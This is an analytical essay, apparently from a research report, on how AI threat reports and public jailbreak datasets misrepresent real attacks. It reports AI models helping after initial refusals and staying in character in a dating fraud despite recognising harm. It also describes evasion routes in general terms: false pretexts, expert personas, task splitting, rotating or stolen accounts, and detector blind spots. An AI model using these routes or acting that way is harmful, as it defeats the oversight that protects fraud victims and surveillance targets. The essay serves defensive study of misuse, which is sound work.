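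The University of Edinburgh presents the argument as a claim about most cybercriminals, but the study excludes states and serious organised crime, and the forums in its database are open to anyone. The researchers acknowledge that some communities may have moved to Discord or Telegram and that the most effective users may have no incentive to post. Dupont and colleagues included forums that admit members only by invitation or after vetting, and they judged that 32% of the conversations they kept showed a high level of technical expertise. Their selection was far from random, and expertise doesn't necessarily mean inventing new methods, but the open forums clearly don't represent all cybercriminals.

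Hughes and colleagues at Cambridge could tell that their data were missing real activity in at least one area. Companies and police have reported criminals using cloned voices and faked video to defraud businesses, but on the forums the researchers found mostly speculation and discussion of news reports about such frauds. They concluded that these frauds were probably confined to more professional groups, whose conversations they couldn't see.

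## What AI companies detect and what they publish

Companies that host AI models can see some of the professional groups that are missing from criminal forums. Outsiders learn about these groups mainly from threat reports, in which an AI company describes misuse that it found and stopped. A case appears in a threat report only if the company notices something suspicious, investigates it, acts on it and decides to publish, and each step leaves out some attackers.

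### From a suspicious request to a published case

One investigation in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) began when an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application about genetically altering the chikungunya virus. Investigators then found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer service.

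Filters are less likely to flag attackers whose requests look ordinary. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes malware that asked Google's Gemini model for short pieces of code. Google concluded that the prompts would probably not look malicious to anyone who didn't know their source. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions resembled those of a normal role-play service, and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

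Splitting a task can have the same effect. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian attacker, but its safeguards worked less consistently once the attacker divided the job into small tasks. In the biology section of its report, Anthropic observes that people who reveal malicious intent are often less sophisticated. All of these examples are public because the disguise eventually failed, so they can't show how many attackers were never detected.

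Other investigations begin with a tip or with a group that the company already knows. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to a propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI's warning about a repeat offender on its platform led Anthropic to someone producing fake grassroots posts in Kenya. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw one hacking group use Gemini to look for email addresses, then target the same accounts in a phishing campaign. Companies are more likely to get such leads about attackers who have a record or leave traces elsewhere, and may never get one about a lone fraudster whom nobody is watching.

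Investigators then have to connect scattered activity to a person or group, which is harder when attackers use many accounts. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes tools that pool accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and can hide an individual user's pattern of requests. A French-speaking activist hacker in Anthropic's report used only stolen API keys, which let software use somebody's account, for a month, and the hacker's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners.

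Attackers can also divide a job between providers, so that each may see only a harmless-looking part of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reports that more attackers appeared to be doing this. The dating studio used Claude for conversations, a second company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model for pictures.

Some services offer zero data retention, so the provider doesn't keep customers' prompts or the model's answers. The covert biology platform used such a service to hide its users' requests. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that offered zero data retention. A filter can still block a request as it arrives on these services, but investigators have few records to review afterwards.

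Users' carelessness helps investigators a great deal. Iranian propagandists hid their location with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which route traffic through other countries, but repeatedly told Claude where they worked. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes Iranian hackers who asked Gemini for help with a script that contained their server's address and encryption key. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scam workers in Cambodia who gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. Threat reports therefore probably overrepresent people who carelessly reveal information to the chatbot.

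Once a company has enough evidence, it usually bans the accounts, but a ban doesn't show that anyone used a jailbreak. Anthropic banned the researchers in two toxin-related cases for using Claude from countries it doesn't serve, and its filters had largely let their work through. Systems that detect fake accounts also remove many users, some of whom may have been misusing the model in ways that nobody examined. Some people return under new names and are banned again, so one attacker can account for several bans.

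The last step is choosing what to publish. Anthropic warns that its cases are examples of the most notable and novel activity it found and "aren't typical misuse". It doesn't say how it judged novelty or how many cases it left out. In the invented example, the provider published private jailbreaks at five times the rate of other attacks it had noticed. Anthropic's preference for novelty could be weaker or stronger than that, and outsiders can't measure it.

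### Google's reports from January 2025 to May 2026

Google's reports seem to show attackers moving from copied jailbreaks to more elaborate methods. A section heading in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), published in January, described jailbreak attempts as basic and based on publicly available prompts, and Google had seen only a handful of them. In one example relayed by Fortune (2025), a group tried several public prompts while asking Gemini for attack code. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reported that state-backed groups from more than 20 countries had misused Gemini without finding new techniques.

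By November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing false pretexts that attackers gave Gemini. Gemini refused to identify weaknesses in a computer system that a China-linked attacker had broken into, but gave useful help after the attacker claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a legitimate hacking competition. Gemini also refused requests from the Iranian hackers who exposed their server, and they claimed to be students working on a final project or a paper.

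The two 2026 reports add expert personas, in which the attacker claims to be a security professional or tells the model that it is one. They also describe much more automation. Google Threat Intelligence Group identified over 100,000 prompts in one campaign to copy Gemini's reasoning abilities, and in May it reported that a North Korean hacking group had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse software flaws.

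Later reports also drew on much more evidence than the first. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Nation State Backed Groups Using AI for Malicious Purposes* (2025) describes the first report as covering use of the Gemini web application.

| Report | Main evidence | How attackers sought forbidden help |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Use of Gemini by government-backed groups and propagandists | A few attempts with public prompts |
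| November 2025 | Gemini use, recovered malware, underground adverts | Claims to be a student or competition entrant |
| February 2026 | Gemini use and its links to real attacks, malware, underground services | Expert personas; large-scale querying |
| May 2026 | Gemini use, investigations of break-ins, Google's wider research | Expert personas; automated querying; pooled and disguised accounts |

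Some attackers did change their behaviour. After the competition story worked once, the China-linked attacker kept using it for phishing and other tasks. By May 2026, attackers also had new public software that could automatically register premium AI accounts, pass anti-bot checks and immediately cancel the subscriptions. Such activity requires specific programs and leaves technical traces, so it is reasonably good evidence of a real change.

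Detection improved as well. Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledged that in late 2025 it had learned more about how misuse of Gemini contributed to real operations by finding links between the two. The May report also used evidence from Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins for clients. These investigations can reveal attacks in which nobody used Gemini.

When a company studies a wider range of evidence, its new findings can look like a change in attackers' behavior. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, wrote in November 2025 that attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity and were experimenting with malware that uses a model during an attack. One of the programs behind that conclusion was used by Russian military hackers against Ukraine. It got its commands from Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, so a study of Gemini's logs could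 not have found it.

Labels changed too. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group presented the expert persona as a sign of interest in AI agents. In May, it called the same practice "persona-driven jailbreaking" and listed it under MITRE's category for jailbreaks. Someone counting jailbreaks in the two reports would find an increase even if attackers were writing the same prompts. Google doesn't establish that Gemini would have refused these requests without the persona, so some may not have been jailbreaks.

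The evidence for a shift from public prompts to pretexts is therefore weak. Attackers could easily have been using pretexts in 2024 without Google singling them out. They may also still be pasting public prompts that Google no longer considers worth mentioning. The reports are better evidence of growth in automation and disguised access than of any change in the most common attack route.

The most serious case in the May report came from outside Google's logs. Google Threat Intelligence Group found criminals planning a mass attack with a zero-day exploit. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, but it required a valid password. Google had high confidence that the criminals had used an AI model to find and exploit the flaw, but did not believe the model was Gemini. The code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, both typical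 of AI-written programs.

Google doesn't identify the model or explain how the criminals got it to help. They could have used a jailbreak, a plausible pretext, a model with no safeguards or a plain request. A more careful criminal could have deleted the comments and the invented score, leaving Google with much less reason to suspect AI.

### Case by case through Anthropic's September 2026 report

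Anthropic's report is much longer than most and covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It contains 37 cases, not counting the copying of Claude by rival developers. The table follows Anthropic's view of who was responsible and groups cases with the same entries.

| Case | How Anthropic found it | What it reports about getting past safeguards |
|---|---|---|
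| Hacking: Russian espionage group; Chinese-speaking espionage team | Not explained | Nothing about refusals |
| Hacking: data thieves linked to the ShinyHunters group | Not explained | They used AI keys stolen from victims |
| Hacking: fake reseller of Claude access | Not explained | It stole customers' credentials and sold them |
| Hacking: Russian-speaking extortionist | Not explained | Stolen keys; failed to reach an unreleased model |
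| Hacking: French-speaking activist | Not explained | Stolen keys; requests mixed with the owners' traffic |
| Propaganda: radio station in the Central African Republic | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner | Claude refused to name real people as militants; the user switched to anonymous sources |
| Propaganda: French advertising agency's fake news sites | Existing regional investigation | Nothing about refusals |
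| Propaganda: election platform in Malaysia | Internal detection | Claude refused some requests; the user negotiated milder wording |
| Propaganda: Russian state media | Internal detection | A user told Claude to drop its warnings about unverified claims |
| Propaganda: Iranian state bodies | Internal investigation | VPNs and foreign phone numbers |
| Propaganda: fake news in Bangladesh | Internal investigation | 29 rotating accounts |
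| Propaganda: Iranian opposition group; campaign directed by the United Arab Emirates | Internal investigation | Nothing about refusals |
| Propaganda: fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | Nothing about refusals |
| Surveillance: Chinese operation against Uyghurs in Syria | Not explained | Claude declined several of the most severe requests |
| Surveillance: Chinese local security bodies | Not explained | Claude refused one request, then gave in; elsewhere it complied for many sessions |
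| Surveillance: Chinese "public opinion" contractor | Not explained | The user told Claude to play a government analyst |
| Surveillance: two Iranian security units | Not explained | Claude refused explicit profiling but not many requests for spying software |
| Surveillance: Iranian malware developer | Not explained | Splitting the work succeeded more often than direct requests |
| Surveillance: Gulf social media profiling; Chinese files on religious groups; phone interception in Mali; Iranian profiling of Israelis; Iranian tracking of the US Navy | Not explained | Nothing specific about refusals |
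| Weapons: guided rockets in Yemen | Internal investigation | Safeguards blocked many requests; the users hid their purpose and split the work |
| Weapons: Chinese anti-torpedo system | Internal investigation | The user claimed to be a US defence manufacturer and split the work |
| Weapons: Russian drone swarm; Chinese electronic warfare software | Internal investigation | The users split the work; the Russian team also evaded regional blocks |
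| Weapons: buying goods for Russian defence customers | Not explained | VPNs; each request looked mundane |
| Weapons: Chinese research on foreign microwave weapons | Not explained | Nothing about refusals |
| Biology: covert platform for virologists | Filter blocked a request | Zero data retention; refused requests went to another company's model |
| Biology: bird flu researcher | Not explained | Filters confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
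| Biology: orthopoxvirus grant application | Not explained | Access through a reseller; the filters did not block it |
| Biology: venom research; toxin redesign | Not explained | Filters mostly let the work through, by design |
| Fraud: dating apps | Not explained | Instructions resembled ordinary role-play |

Anthropic does not say how it found 23 of the 37 cases, including all six hacking cases and all ten surveillance cases. For nine more, it mentions only an investigation. It found the other five through two internal detections, two tips and one blocked request. Readers cannot tell from these figures what share of attacks the filters catch, or which kinds of attackers are discovered only through tips.

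The hacking section has the largest gap. Some of these users had Claude run commands inside victims' networks and steal data, but Anthropic doesn't describe any refusals or explain how anyone persuaded the model to help. Stolen keys gave several attackers access and cover but don't explain why Claude helped. The attackers may have used false pretexts or split up their work, or Claude may have complied without either. A security team would need to know which to prevent similar attacks.

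The methods Anthropic does describe are usually simple, such as milder wording, a false role or a series of small tasks. Those in the Cisco Talos logs also seemed simple, but both sources may overrepresent careless attackers.

The section on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, describes more systematic work. Seven Chinese AI labs tried to copy Claude's abilities, partly by making it reveal its full reasoning, which Anthropic hides. One lab sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would work. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. This is a real example of automated search by an organisation with the money and motive to do it, but it doesn't show that criminals are doing the same.

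In the hacking section, Anthropic states that "no malicious activity was found" on Claude Fable or Mythos, its strongest models. Anthropic may have missed some, and it doesn't publish the detection rates needed to judge how likely that is. Would-be attackers also had limited opportunities, because the general public can't use Mythos and Anthropic released Fable for general use only in June 2026, more than halfway through the period.

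There is some evidence that the stronger safeguards helped. Zhipu, one of the Chinese labs, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and one from another American company. The bird flu researcher also ended up using weaker models. But if attackers move to models with fewer safeguards, the strongest model can have a clean record even if overall misuse hasn't fallen.

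### OpenAI's 2026 reports

OpenAI's reports describe operations and the people behind them in more detail than how those people got the model to help. The February report has seven named cases: two scams, four covert influence campaigns and one apparent attempt to gather information on US officials and policy analysts and approach them. For the two scams, the main evidence of harm was what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT. In one, they appeared to be dealing with hundreds of targets and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify the figures.

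The same report shows that a refusal may reveal little about what happens next. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT and described other campaigns that used locally run AI models. OpenAI learned this only because the user returned to ChatGPT.

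Internal reports also exposed the Russian operation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write these reports for a superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign material. They did use ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains that the internal reports revealed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

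This was valuable intelligence about Russian propaganda, but security teams can learn very little about jailbreaks from it, because nobody needs a jailbreak to get help with a status report. OpenAI's August report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), is similar. Investigators looking into AI-written social media posts discovered a fake expert institute with a website full of copied academic work. The campaign seems to have reached few people, but OpenAI thought it worth describing because of its elaborate construction.

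Counting cases in these reports would produce meaningless trends and shares. OpenAI published seven named cases together in February, one in August and two in October, which reflects how it packages its findings. Four of the ten cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) probably originated in China, but this doesn't mean that China accounted for 40% of the misuse OpenAI found, let alone 40% of all misuse.

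OpenAI and Anthropic rate influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far the material spreads. They have no comparable scale for safeguards. A reader can learn that a campaign reached category five, but not whether the model refused at first, how many attempts the user needed or whether the same method still works.

### What the companies leave out

None of the reports gives the total number of attacks the company detected, so nobody can calculate what share it published. Anthropic comes closest in its biology section. It searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in hostile countries and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search covered only one kind of user, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the efforts had worrying potential.

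AI companies can measure the scale of misuse when they choose to. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba's attempts to copy Claude between May and July 2026, and gives counts for four other Chinese labs. It gives no comparable count of requests for any of the hacking cases. Copying campaigns may be easier to count because they are large and repetitive, but they also threaten Anthropic's own business.

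None of the reports estimates how many attacks the company missed, although planted attacks or random audits would make an estimate possible.

The companies also publish few prompts. Google Threat Intelligence Group published a short example of an expert persona, and the February edition included several prompts from malware. Without the refused requests and the rest of the conversation, readers can't judge whether the persona made any difference.

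### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to withhold a working jailbreak, since other people could copy it before the company fixes the problem. They may also withhold details for privacy, as Anthropic did with the names of the biologists, their institutions and their countries, because it did not claim that the biologists intended harm and thought that identifying them might endanger them. Publishing details can also warn suspects or damage a legal case, and some companies, including Microsoft, have taken attackers to court.

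These reasons apply much less to totals. A company could publish the number of cases it confirmed, the number it described and the rules it used to choose between them without helping anybody write a jailbreak. It could also divide its cases into broad families, such as false pretexts and public prompts. Detection rates by route are more sensitive, because attackers would learn from them which route the company watches least, but a company could still give them to an independent auditor.

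Companies probably withhold failures partly to protect their reputations. A company that published every failure would look less safe than a competitor that published nothing, even if it was just better at finding them. But reputation can also be a reason to publish, since a report about catching foreign spies makes the company look vigilant and its models look powerful.

Critics have accused AI companies of using threat reports to promote themselves. Some security researchers made this complaint about Anthropic's November 2025 report on a largely automated Chinese espionage campaign. The report lacked the technical details others would need to check it. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic addressed part of the criticism by including internet addresses, domains and other traces for many cases. But it also praised the safeguards on its newest models, accused competitors of theft and argued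 for restricting advanced biology features to approved users.

The report includes some admissions that are embarrassing for Anthropic, so it is more than an advertisement. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the dating conversations that Anthropic sampled, even when it had identified the harm in its reasoning. It also helped a user build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Given these admissions, Anthropic's self-interest is a poor reason to dismiss individual cases, especially those with traces that others can check, but it could still make the selection unrepresentative.

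### What providers know and share privately

Despite their gaps, threat reports contain information that only AI companies could provide. An AI company may see people planning a propaganda campaign, which a social media company usually sees only after it has started. Anthropic found several campaigns before they had built an audience. The reports can also show that a method works in practice, as Google's did for the competition pretext.

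Companies also tell one another more than they tell the public. Anthropic gave other AI labs its findings on how the dating studio had used their models, and told Apple and Google how the apps had evaded store reviews. It published only a sample of the French agency's fake news sites and makes the full list available separately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives them another way to exchange information about threats and weaknesses. Defenders at these companies may therefore know much more about jailbreaks than the public record suggests.

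It is hard to know how much sharing information improves companies' knowledge of jailbreak methods. The exchanges Anthropic describes mostly concern accounts, websites and the people behind them. These details help another company find the same attacker but don't necessarily explain how the attacker got past the safeguards. Developers outside these arrangements, and the security teams of ordinary businesses, may see only what is published. Sharing also can't reveal attacks that every participating company missed.

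Sharing tips makes the companies' reports less independent. A tip from OpenAI led to Anthropic's Kenyan case, so if both companies described that operator, readers could easily mistake one discovery for two.

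## How research datasets inherit these biases

Most researchers can't see providers' logs, so many study jailbreaks through in-the-wild datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations that real users wrote. Someone had to make that material public, so the datasets inherit any biases in what was shared. Researchers also reuse one another's datasets, so posting habits on one website in 2023 can still influence a paper in 2026.

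### One website's prompts in study after study

For *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), Liu, Deng and colleagues collected 78 prompts over about 11 weeks in early 2023 from JailbreakChat, the site where visitors voted on reusable templates. They considered the site a reliable source and noted its claim to have the largest collection of ChatGPT jailbreaks on the internet.

Three of the researchers sorted the 78 prompts into ten patterns and three broad types, and a prompt could belong to more than one. They classified 76 (97%) as "pretending", which includes role-play and imaginary experiments, and called this the most prevalent strategy among attackers. But they had counted templates on one site rather than attacks, and their definition of a jailbreak prompt covered only general templates.

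*GPTFUZZER* (2023) describes a tool that makes new jailbreaks by altering old ones, starting with 77 of these templates. To train a model that judges whether an attack has worked, the tool's developers combined each template with 100 questions, some of which also came from Liu and colleagues, and labelled ChatGPT's 7,700 answers by hand. The judge was 96% accurate on questions it had not seen, but the test used the same 77 templates as the training, so it can't show how well the judge would handle an unfamiliar jailbreak. The paper acknowledges that the tool's output often shared wording or structure with the originals, and that finding new patterns of attack was difficult.

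Other researchers took prompts directly from JailbreakChat. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) used ten of the site's most popular templates as a baseline for a new automated attack. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a shared set of tests, included JailbreakChat prompts in a public repository of attacks and suggested using the repository as initial training data for defences.

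Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026) continued this reuse in *NeuronFuzz*, taking their starting templates from the same site in August 2026. They classed 40 of the 64 templates in their main tests (63%) as role-play or fiction, compared with the 97% that Liu and colleagues had classed as pretending. The two studies drew on much the same prompts, but Xu and colleagues gave each template only one category.

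*TERM* (November 2026) tests a new defence against seven kinds of attack. One is a persona prompt that was the most popular template on JailbreakChat in 2023. *TERM* credits the prompt to Shen and colleagues, whose collection includes material from JailbreakChat. A reader who followed the citations could easily mistake one prompt from one website for evidence from several independent sources.

Much current work relies on shared public collections, though not always on JailbreakChat. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) trains a filter on one public dataset, WildGuardMix, then tests it on that dataset and three others. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (October 2026) both trains and tests a detector on material from JailbreakBench. The training data includes 100 of the benchmark's 100 harmful requests, so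 the detector had apparently seen all of them before the test. Companies use public collections too. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* evaluates safety classifiers on ToxicChat, a public dataset, as well as on internal data.

### Who appears in public chat logs

Chat logs may seem less selective than a jailbreak site because they include ordinary conversations as well as jailbreaks. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian combined six collections for *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (July 2025). Two of them, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, each supplied about a million conversations between members of the public and chatbots. According to Piet and colleagues, WildChat's data came from a model that anyone could reach online.

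ShareGPT, which has since closed, supplied another 91,000 conversations. Its users decided which chats to publish, and the site encouraged them to share their "wildest ChatGPT conversations", so surprising or funny answers were more likely to enter the collection than dull but useful ones.

Someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid a service that records and releases conversations, because anyone can search the released dataset, including police and developers who want to block the jailbreaks in it. A cautious attacker could use a stolen account or an uncensored model instead. Commercial providers also keep logs, but they normally don't publish them.

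Public logs probably contain some serious misuse, because some criminals aren't cautious, like the scam workers who told ChatGPT their occupation. But we can't use the logs to estimate how common such misuse is elsewhere. The LMSYS and ShareGPT collections also date from 2023, before many people used coding agents that run commands on a computer, so they contain nothing comparable to the Cisco Talos logs, where attackers relied on such tools.

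### Do human jailbreaks have a "practical ceiling"?

Creo and colleagues found that jailbreaks in their data were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, so they concluded that there was "a practical ceiling on the complexity of human-generated jailbreaks". Their 2,224,629 conversations came from six collections: the three already described, a public collection called OASST2, and the records of contests at two meetings of DEF CON, a hacker conference.

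Software, rather than human readers, identified the jailbreaks. It gave each side of a conversation a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counted as toxic. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the chatbot were toxic, a failed one if only the user was, and normal otherwise. By this method, about 5% of the conversations were jailbreaks, including 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures.

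Creo and colleagues used toxicity as a substitute for jailbreaking because intent is hard to measure in existing data, but it is a poor substitute. A user who swears at a chatbot and gets a rude reply would count as a successful jailbreaker. A user who politely claims to be a security tester and obtains working malware would probably count as normal, because neither side wrote anything toxic. The method could therefore miss the false pretexts that often worked in the Cisco Talos logs.

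A check by Piet and colleagues suggests how large this problem could be. To find harmless prompts in WildChat, they had an open model answer each prompt and used OpenAI's moderation filter to find toxic answers. They then read the 1,200 prompts that had produced toxic answers and found that only 54 (4.5%) were jailbreaks.

The two teams used different filters, and Piet and colleagues were mainly interested in reusable jailbreaks, so the 4.5% doesn't apply directly to the larger study. But mislabelling on anything like that scale would hide real differences. Creo and colleagues measured differences with Cliff's delta:

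*δ = P(a jailbreak scores higher than a normal conversation) − P(it scores lower)*

A δ of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher, and a δ of 1 means that every jailbreak scores higher than every normal conversation. If only 4.5% of the supposed jailbreaks were real and the rest resembled normal conversations, δ could not exceed 0.045, even if every real jailbreak were more complex than every normal conversation.

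The reported average difference was 0.016, which means that, ignoring ties, the first group would score higher in about 50.8% of random pairs. The average covers 36 comparisons, using 12 measures for each of three pairs of groups, one of which compares successful jailbreaks with failed ones. Positive and negative differences also cancel out. For example, successful jailbreaks tended to be longer than normal conversations (δ = 0.20) but had less varied vocabulary (δ = −0.18), and these average to 0.01. Still, only three of the 36 differences were larger than 0.15, the level below which the researchers considered them negligible, so cancellation isn't the main reason for the low average.

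The measures describe only properties of the text, such as its readability and how easily it can be compressed. They don't measure how long someone took to find a jailbreak, how many earlier attempts failed or how much specialist knowledge a convincing pretext required. A plainly worded request could be the last step of a carefully planned attack.

The study also has less data on dedicated jailbreakers than its total suggests. For the complexity analysis, the researchers took up to 10,000 conversations of each type from each collection, which left 103,981. They described the DEF CON and ShareGPT collections as coming from "advanced communities", but most of the conversations they read in samples weren't jailbreak attempts. The largest differences in complexity were between the two DEF CON contests. Creo and colleagues treat this as further evidence that complexity doesn't depend much on who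 is attacking. It could equally mean that the task people are given affects their writing more than their skill does.

Their statistical argument for a ceiling on complexity has another weakness. They tested whether complexity followed a power law, in which extreme values are relatively common, found that it never did, and took this as a sign that complexity was bounded. But the two alternatives they tested, the exponential and lognormal distributions, have no upper limit either. Ruling out a power law means only that very complex jailbreaks are rarer than a power law would predict.

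In these collections, users who wrote toxic messages generally didn't write in a more complicated way than other users. This fits the evidence that many jailbreaks are simple, and suggests that a filter that flags only strange or elaborate text will miss many attempts. In WildChat, the only collection that allowed comparisons over a long period, the toxicity and complexity of users' messages also stayed roughly constant. The toxicity of the chatbot's replies fell in June 2023 and mostly stayed lower, which the researchers attribute to updates to OpenAI's models.

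These results don't establish a limit on attackers in general. Creo and colleagues acknowledge that they can describe jailbreaks only "as they have been attempted by users during the study period", and that researchers might develop more sophisticated methods for others to copy. Experts paid by companies have already produced complex jailbreaks that are missing from the logs. Yet the paper concludes that defence is outpacing attack and that developers needn't prepare for endless escalation. Developers who follow that advice are assuming that the most capable attackers resemble the people in public chat logs.

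### What JailbreaksOverTime measures

In April 2025, Piet and colleagues studied how quickly a jailbreak detector becomes outdated. Their dataset, JailbreaksOverTime, contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They write that testing on providers' real traffic would be most accurate, but that privacy restrictions make it infeasible.

About 900 of the jailbreaks came from the collection by Shen and colleagues. The other 3,000 came from a simulation using 76 JailbreakChat templates, so each template appears about 39 times on average. For each day in the period, the researchers drew ten templates at random. Each draw was equally likely to represent a novice, who favoured templates with the most net votes, or an experienced user, who favoured those gaining votes fastest.

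The researchers then filled each template with a harmful request from another dataset. Real people wrote the templates, but there is no evidence that anyone sent most of these combinations to a chatbot. The votes also don't show how often people used each template.

In the simulation, the researchers also treated the day a jailbreak template's votes peaked as its first appearance. The data therefore omit any earlier period when only a few people knew the template, which is when it would have been most like a private jailbreak.

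Piet and colleagues excluded jailbreaks that take several messages or serve a single purpose. They also excluded automated attacks, which they considered rarer, more expensive and harder to carry out. They believed that most jailbreaks seen in the wild were reusable templates. That may be true, but the sites where people had seen jailbreaks favoured such templates, so the belief could also result from selection bias.

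Over nine months, a detector that the researchers never updated went from missing 0.2% of jailbreaks to missing 5.5%. It was set to wrongly flag about one harmless prompt in 1,000. On a service with 10,000 such jailbreaks a month, the number it missed would rise from 20 to 550.

This result shows that a detector can become outdated even when attacks change slowly, and it probably understates the problem with private methods. In the simulation, a template from the first month could reappear throughout the year with a different request attached, so many of the later tests used text the detector had already seen. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector and didn't try to evade it. Someone who keeps a jailbreak private is likely to test it against the safeguards and change it until it works.

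In a separate test, Piet and colleagues ran two kinds of automated attack that weren't in the dataset against a version of the detector that they retrained every week. It caught only 10% of the successful attacks of one kind and 14% of the other. These were published research methods, so the figures don't measure detection of real private jailbreaks, some of which may look much like public ones. But they show that a low miss rate on familiar templates is weak evidence of a low miss rate on new methods. For a method unlike anything in the training data, the miss rate may be high from the first day rather than rising gradually from 0.2%.

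### How detectors find more of what they already know

When a provider trains a detector on known attacks, the detector is best at finding similar ones. The provider adds the attacks it finds to the training data, and the next version gets better at finding the same kinds. Attacks that the first version missed never reach the training data, or they enter it labeled "harmless".

In a hypothetical example, a provider faces 500 attacks with copied public prompts and 500 private jailbreaks each year. Its first detector catches 90% of the public prompts and 10% of the private jailbreaks, so public prompts make up 450 of the 500 attacks it finds. The provider retrains the detector on those 500 attacks, and it then catches 95% of the public prompts but only 5% of the private jailbreaks. It still finds 500 attacks a year, but the share that are public prompts has risen from 90% to 95%. The provider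 might conclude that private jailbreaks have become rarer, even though attackers haven't changed their behavior.

The weekly retraining by Piet and colleagues involves a version of this process. The detector labelled each week's prompts, and the researchers treated those labels as correct when they trained the next version. With a month of human-labelled data to start from, this worked as well as having people label everything, and the detector caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks at the strictest setting. With only a week of human-labelled data, the detector's early mistakes became part of its training data, and retraining made it slightly worse. Set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless prompts, it caught 97.5% of the jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% for a detector that was never retrained and 99.8% for one retrained with human labels.

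Recent work on other detectors shows how much the choice of examples matters. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that look for signs of an attack in a model's internal activity. It focuses most on MTK, which compares each new prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful. The table shows the share of each of three kinds of attack that MTK caught on four open models, at a setting meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts.

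| Kind of attack | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts collected in the wild | 96% | 94% | 94% | 73% |
| Requests translated into Zulu | 3% | 75% | 69% | 11% |
| One kind of machine-optimised suffix | 11% | 0.2% | 100% | 3% |

MTK performed well on in-the-wild prompts, which researchers can collect most easily, but sometimes missed nearly all prompts of another kind. Even the 100% detection rate for Mistral was unreliable, because detection of the same suffix attack ranged from 0% to 100% when Tehabsim and colleagues drew different reference prompts.

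They then replaced 200 of the harmful reference prompts with examples resembling the suffix attack. On Llama 3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other 11 kinds fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, detection of the suffix attack fell from 44% to 32%, averaged over three sets of reference prompts, and detection of the others fell from 47% to 10%. Replacing the same prompts with ordinary harmful requests had no such effect on Llama 3, so the effect there depended on the type of example.

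This is good evidence for one step of the feedback loop, because it shows that adding examples of one attack can make a detector worse at finding others. The study did not follow a working detector through years of retraining, so the complete loop remains an inference. *DoubtProbe* (2026), another paper on defences, makes the related point that detectors trained on a limited range of attacks have difficulty covering all the forms that optimised attacks can take.

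Developers can weaken the loop by looking for a jailbreak's effects instead of familiar wording. Piet and colleagues built a second system that starts with toxic answers. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request, then combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests and checks whether the model answers those too. This system caught 51% and 79% of the successful automated attacks, far more than the ordinary detector. But it works only if the first answer looks toxic and the jailbreak is reusable. A false pretext that fits one task would usually fail with the other requests, so the system would miss it.

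### Tests that no longer depend on forum prompts

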